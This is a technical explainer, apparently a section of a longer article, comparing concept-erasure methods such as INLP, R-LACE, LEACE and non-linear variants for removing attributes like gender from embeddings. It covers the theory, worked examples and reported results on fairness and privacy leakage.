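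The surgeon and nurse dataset fits the arithmetic above. About 88% of the people in it are male surgeons or female nurses, so removing gender also removes much of what distinguishes the professions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because task and concept also agree in 90% of the training tweets and comments. But those two datasets have equal numbers of examples for each task label, whereas 77% of the training birds are landbirds. A classifier that has lost its useful features can default to the more common label, which would explain an accuracy far below 50% for some waterbirds. Imbalance also mattered in a separate experiment on the tweets. As Pont and Garth raised the share of one task label from 50% to 75%, their own eraser's lead over the best existing one grew from 3.5 to 26.3 points.

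The losses can sometimes be avoided. Pont and Garth trained a small neural network to separate the task from the concept before erasure. With this step, R-LACE reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.66% on the birds and 81.59% on the surgeons and nurses, both higher than without erasure. The network is trained on task labels, which R-LACE doesn't use, so this step is possible only when the vectors' intended use is known in advance.

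## How do INLP, R-LACE and LEACE differ, and where does a linear guarantee end?

R-LACE finds its projection by search, and since the 2024 correction nothing guarantees that the search succeeds. *LEACE* had already made the search unnecessary by proving exactly when linear predictors fail. No linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes of the concept have the same mean vector. This is called linear guardedness. The predictors may include an intercept, a constant added to their weighted sum.

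### Why only the means matter

Any linear predictor's average loss on women is at least as high as the loss from predicting its average output for every woman, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). Since the predictor is linear, that average output is its output at the women's mean vector. The same holds for men, so if both groups have the same mean vector, they also have the same average output. Predicting that number for everyone would therefore do at least as well as the original predictor.

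Logistic regression shows why unequal means always leak. Start from the best constant guess, which gives everyone the probability p̄, the share of people with label 1. The direction in which the weights should move to lower the loss is the vector r from R-LACE's update, now equal to

Σₙ (yₙ − p̄)xₙ = N p̄(1 − p̄)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where N is the number of examples and μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means. If the means differ, this vector is not zero, and a small step along it beats the constant guess.

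The theorem solves R-LACE's classification game for k = 1. As with linear regression, no eraser can push the loss above that of the best constant guess. Deleting the direction μ₁ − μ₀ makes the means equal and reaches this level. With logistic loss, any orthogonal projection that leaves part of the difference in place falls short, so there is only one solution. R-LACE's 50,000 iterations were approximating the difference between two averages. (The game as Ravfogel and colleagues print it has no intercept, and the result needs one.)

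This exact solution is mean projection, the single projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied to GloVe. They had no proof that it stops every linear predictor, and the corrected R-LACE paper credits *LEACE* with proving that one direction is enough. For a concept with c classes, the differences between the class means span at most c − 1 dimensions, so LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common label.

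### The LEACE formula

Equal means require an eraser to delete the mean difference, but leave it free to adjust the other coordinates. An orthogonal projection makes no use of this freedom. LEACE does, with the formula

r(x) = x − Σ^½ Q Σ^−½ (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of all the representations and Σ is now their covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^−½ "whitens" the data, or rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. LEACE centres and whitens a vector, picks out the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original vector. No other linear map, with or without an added constant, equalises the means with a smaller mean squared change to the data.

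For two classes the formula becomes simpler. Write δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and w = Σ⁻¹δ. Then

r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / wᵀδ.

Up to scale, w is the weight vector of a least-squares regression on the label, which is what INLP deletes when its classifier is a least-squares regression. On centred data, the three methods compare as follows:

- INLP measures each vector along w and subtracts along w.
- R-LACE's exact solution measures along δ and subtracts along δ.
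- LEACE measures along w and subtracts along δ.

Subtracting along δ closes the gap between the means, and measuring along w keeps the subtracted amounts as small as possible. The two directions coincide when the data are centred and whitened. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that mean projection is then exactly LEACE. The result also covers a common way of steering language models, deleting a mean difference from the hidden states. Coordinates in real models are correlated, so the choice of eraser usually matters.

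A four-point dataset from *LEACE* shows how much. The label is the second coordinate minus the first, and the first coordinate alone carries no information about it. The table shows where each method moves the points:

| | (1, 2), label +1 | (1, 0), label −1 | (−1, 0), label +1 | (−1, −2), label −1 | Mean squared edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, round 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.5 |
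| INLP, round 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| R-LACE, exact solution | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |

INLP's regression has the weights (−1, 1), so round 1 deletes that direction. The class means still differ afterwards, and a new regression explains 20% of the variance in the label. Round 2 deletes the only remaining direction, which leaves nothing of the data. The original class means, (0, 1) and (0, −1), differ only in the second coordinate, so the exact solution for R-LACE deletes that coordinate. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with the first, which is the best available estimate of the second once the label's contribution is removed.

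R-LACE and LEACE leave the same information here, since only the first coordinate can be recovered from either set of points. This holds whenever two projections delete the same directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear model retrained without regularisation then makes identical predictions from either version. That probably explains why the two methods scored within a point of each other in Pont and Garth's tests, which used newly trained task classifiers.

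The size of the edit matters more when nobody retrains the model that receives the edited vectors. *LEACE* tests this by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal eraser that deletes the same covariances raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. Deleting random directions left it at 0.69. However, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, as when it moves (1, 0) to (1, 1). At some layers the vectors grew until the model's output was no longer a number. Blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection fixed this.

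In a direct comparison on BERT's vectors for biographies, only LEACE brought gender prediction down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster, because it needs only averages and covariances, which take one pass over the data to collect.

### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

These differences change what researchers conclude about language models. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study by Elazar and colleagues with all three erasers. The table gives BERT's word prediction accuracy after each erasure, starting from 94%, with the accuracy after the same number of random deletions in brackets:

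| Erased labels | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 9% (5%) | 79% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 15% (5%) | 65% (94%) | 71% (94%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73% (90%) | 87% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

INLP's result for the dependency labels is as hard to interpret as it was in the original study. Mean projection and LEACE deleted 41 directions. Deleting 41 random directions did almost no damage, so for these two methods it is reasonable to attribute the loss to the missing label information.

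Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the correct dependency labels back to the edited model. Accuracy rose to 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other information too. They report a single run of each experiment, but most of the gaps are large.

Coarse parts of speech appear much less important when LEACE removes them. Elazar and colleagues measured a drop of 32 points with INLP, but the drop with LEACE is four. Mean projection causes a drop three to seven points larger than LEACE does on each property. Both should remove the same linear information, so the difference probably arises because mean projection changes the representations more. In the part-of-speech experiments in *LEACE*, the layer where erasure did the most damage also changed, from BERT's sixth with INLP to its eleventh with LEACE.

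### What equal means leave behind

The abstract of *LEACE* states that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". The theorem is narrower because it concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss.

Suppose that erasure leaves a single coordinate x. Every example in class A has x = 0. In class B, three-quarters of the examples have x = 1 and one quarter have x = −3, so the mean is also 0. Logistic regression learns a weight of zero. A positive weight would help with the examples at 1, but it would push those at −3 three times as far in the wrong direction, and there are a third as many of them. The linear rule "x above 0.5 means class B" is still right for all of A and three-quarters of B, which is 87.5% accuracy if the classes are the same size. The absolute value of x, which is not a linear function, separates the classes perfectly.

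This matters for fairness because many decisions use a threshold. An employer who shortlists everyone with x above 0.5 would accept three-quarters of class B and nobody from class A, although the two classes have the same average x.

An erased concept can also leak when one classifier's output becomes another's input. Multiclass logistic regression turns its linear scores into probabilities with softmax, a non-linear function. A second classifier that receives these probabilities may recover the concept, as *LEACE* notes, citing *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023). In the example above, the logistic function, which is softmax for two classes, turns x into an average probability of 0.50 for class A and 0.56 for class B. The averages differ again, so a second linear classifier can use the difference to help predict the class.

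The class means are equal only on the data used to fit the eraser, and a gap remains on new data. He et al. show that, for a concept with a strong signal, the gap's squared length after whitening grows in proportion to D/n, where n is the number of fitting examples. They tested LEACE on photographs of faces with 85 pairs of attributes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. On the fitting data, linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5, as they must by construction. On new faces, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55 depending on the image model, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. A probe that scores at chance on the fitting data is therefore not evidence of privacy.

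### When the concept and the task are linked

In the nurse and surgeon example, making the average scores of men and women equal overall forced them to be unequal within a profession. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the same conflict arises for any binary task and binary attribute that are statistically associated, as long as the average score still differs between the two task labels. The result concerns the goal of erasing a concept across the whole population, so it applies equally to INLP, R-LACE and LEACE.

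Their main test imagines a hospital that wants to share vectors of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a treatment for the condition. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also show a collapsed lung. They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the means separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. These are the AUROCs on new patients:

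| | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within each diagnosis, better of linear and neural attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made linear diagnosis much worse, mostly because it made treated patients hard to tell from healthy ones. It still left a good deal of information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An audit that ignored the diagnosis would have missed this, because an attacker who didn't know the diagnosis scored only 0.804 at predicting the tube, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone.

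TC-LEACE recovered about three-quarters of the lost diagnostic performance with similar leakage within each diagnosis, but it needs diagnosis labels for fitting and leaves the tube linearly predictable across the whole population. The advantage depends on a strong association. On the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were weakly related, the advantage was small and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

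### The price of non-linear erasure

After R-LACE, non-linear classifiers still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy. To counter such classifiers, one can map the vectors into a larger space with a kernel and erase the concept linearly there, but this protects only against linear predictors in that space. *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel do not transfer well to others.

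Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead train a series of neural encoders to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence between the vectors and the concept. HSIC extends covariance from linear functions to a broad class of smooth ones and, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the two are independent. They continue until the best of several non-linear classifiers predicts the concept at close to chance. On BERT vectors from three datasets, the best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 points short of that.

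Erasing gender with Obliviator lowers profession accuracy much more than erasing it with R-LACE. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured how well frozen BERT vectors still predict professions after Obliviator has reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, which is close to chance. Profession accuracy was about 61% when Obliviator could use profession labels during erasure and 56% when it could not. R-LACE had left it at 79%, but protected only against linear classifiers.

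Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 74% at the same level of gender accuracy, without using profession labels. They train an encoder to compress each vector x into a vector z, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, it can reconstruct x without gender information in z, and an HSIC penalty reduces how much of that information the encoder includes. With vectors from a DeepSeek model, profession accuracy was 76% at a gender accuracy of about 57%, compared with 50% to 70% for Obliviator.

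They also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the concept, then z retains everything else in x. Training does not guarantee either condition, and tests with particular classifiers cannot rule out that a better classifier would recover the concept from z. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, but in the biographies, profession is not independent of gender. He and colleagues prove that, even with non-linear erasers, when a binary task and a binary concept are associated, vectors that are fully independent of the concept but still informative about the task must reveal information about the concept among people with the same task label.
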